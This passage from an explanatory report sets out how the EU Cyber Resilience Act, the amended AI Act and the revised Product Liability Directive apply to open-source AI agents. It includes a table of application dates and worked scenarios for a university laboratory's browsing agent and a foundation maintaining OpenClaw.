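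Published advice conflicts on when stewards must start reporting. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) gives 11 December 2027 for all steward requirements. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, suggests that stewards may have to start earlier. It gives September 2026 as the start for manufacturers and no later date for stewards, who must report to the extent that they are involved in development and meet the same deadlines as manufacturers.

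The text of the act favours OpenSSF's reading. Article 71 makes Article 14, which contains the manufacturers' reporting duty, apply early. That duty applies to stewards only through Article 24, which still takes effect in December 2027. A cautious foundation should still start preparing now to report, because it may need to help manufacturers meet their deadlines.

### Which dates moved in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and delayed some of its rules. The Cyber Resilience Act's dates did not change.

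| Rules | Apply from | Moved? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No |
| AI Act: telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | No |
| AI Act: marking synthetic content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes, by four months |
| AI Act: high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes, by 16 months |
| Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers' reports | 11 September 2026 | No |
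| Cyber Resilience Act: main duties | 11 December 2027 | No |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay for synthetic content does not extend to the other transparency duties. The Commission repeated both dates for the Cyber Resilience Act when it announced its guidance on 27 July in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance, which is not binding, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 17 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026).

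The revised Product Liability Directive is a third law that will soon affect companies that sell agents. It makes manufacturers liable for certain damage from defective products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It leaves out free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on free and open source software* (2024) groups the directive with the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act as laws with special provisions for such software.

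### A university laboratory releases a browsing agent

Suppose a university laboratory publishes a browsing agent under the MIT licence, charges nothing and lets users choose a model. The AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so the laboratory's internal experiments may fall outside the Act. It would be risky to rely on this exclusion after release, because the licence allows anyone to use the agent for any purpose.

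The laboratory could next argue that it has published a component rather than an AI system, or that the open-source exemption applies. Neither argument is certain to hold if the agent comes with a preselected model and can message strangers. A cautious laboratory would make the agent identify itself as AI by default and state in the instructions that nobody may turn it into a high-risk system. This would take perhaps a day's work and would not hinder research. If the laboratory also published weights, it would have to check the separate rules for models.

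The Cyber Resilience Act would probably not apply to the laboratory, since it is not supplying the agent commercially. The laboratory would not normally be an open-source software steward either if it published the code with a paper and then moved on to other work, as XLANG Lab did with OpenAgents. That could change if the university supported the agent for years while companies built products on it. If the researchers founded a company to sell the agent, that company would be a manufacturer.

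The law therefore does little to make a laboratory maintain its code, and a laboratory that abandons its agent may have fewer duties than one that maintains it. This difference could discourage maintenance, but a steward's duties are light enough that they should not deter many universities.

### A foundation maintains an agent for the public

A non-profit foundation that maintains an agent like OpenClaw has a weaker claim to have published only a component, because it releases a finished application under its own name and the public uses it to write to other people. It should assume that the AI Act's transparency rules apply. Its users may have duties too, since anyone who uses the agent for work, such as a freelancer, can be a deployer under the Act. Using it only for private errands does not make someone a deployer.

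Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the foundation is probably a steward if it is a legal person, supports the software continuously and intends it for commercial use. Tencent and Z.ai have announced services based on OpenClaw, which suggests commercial use. Those companies would be manufacturers of any covered products they sold in the EU and would have their own duty to report. The foundation could also become a manufacturer if it sold the agent or used it to profit from other services.

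The paperwork should be manageable. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* tells projects to add a short statement that names their steward and explains where to report vulnerabilities. OpenClaw already has a public policy for sorting security reports, though a steward's policy must also cover secure development. Because its maintainers make the releases, the foundation would be involved enough in development that it would have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities once that duty applies.

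The act's requirement for secure default settings applies to manufacturers, so the foundation can keep offering the public a free version of OpenClaw with the sandbox off. From December 2027, a company that sells a product based on OpenClaw will have to deliver it with secure defaults.
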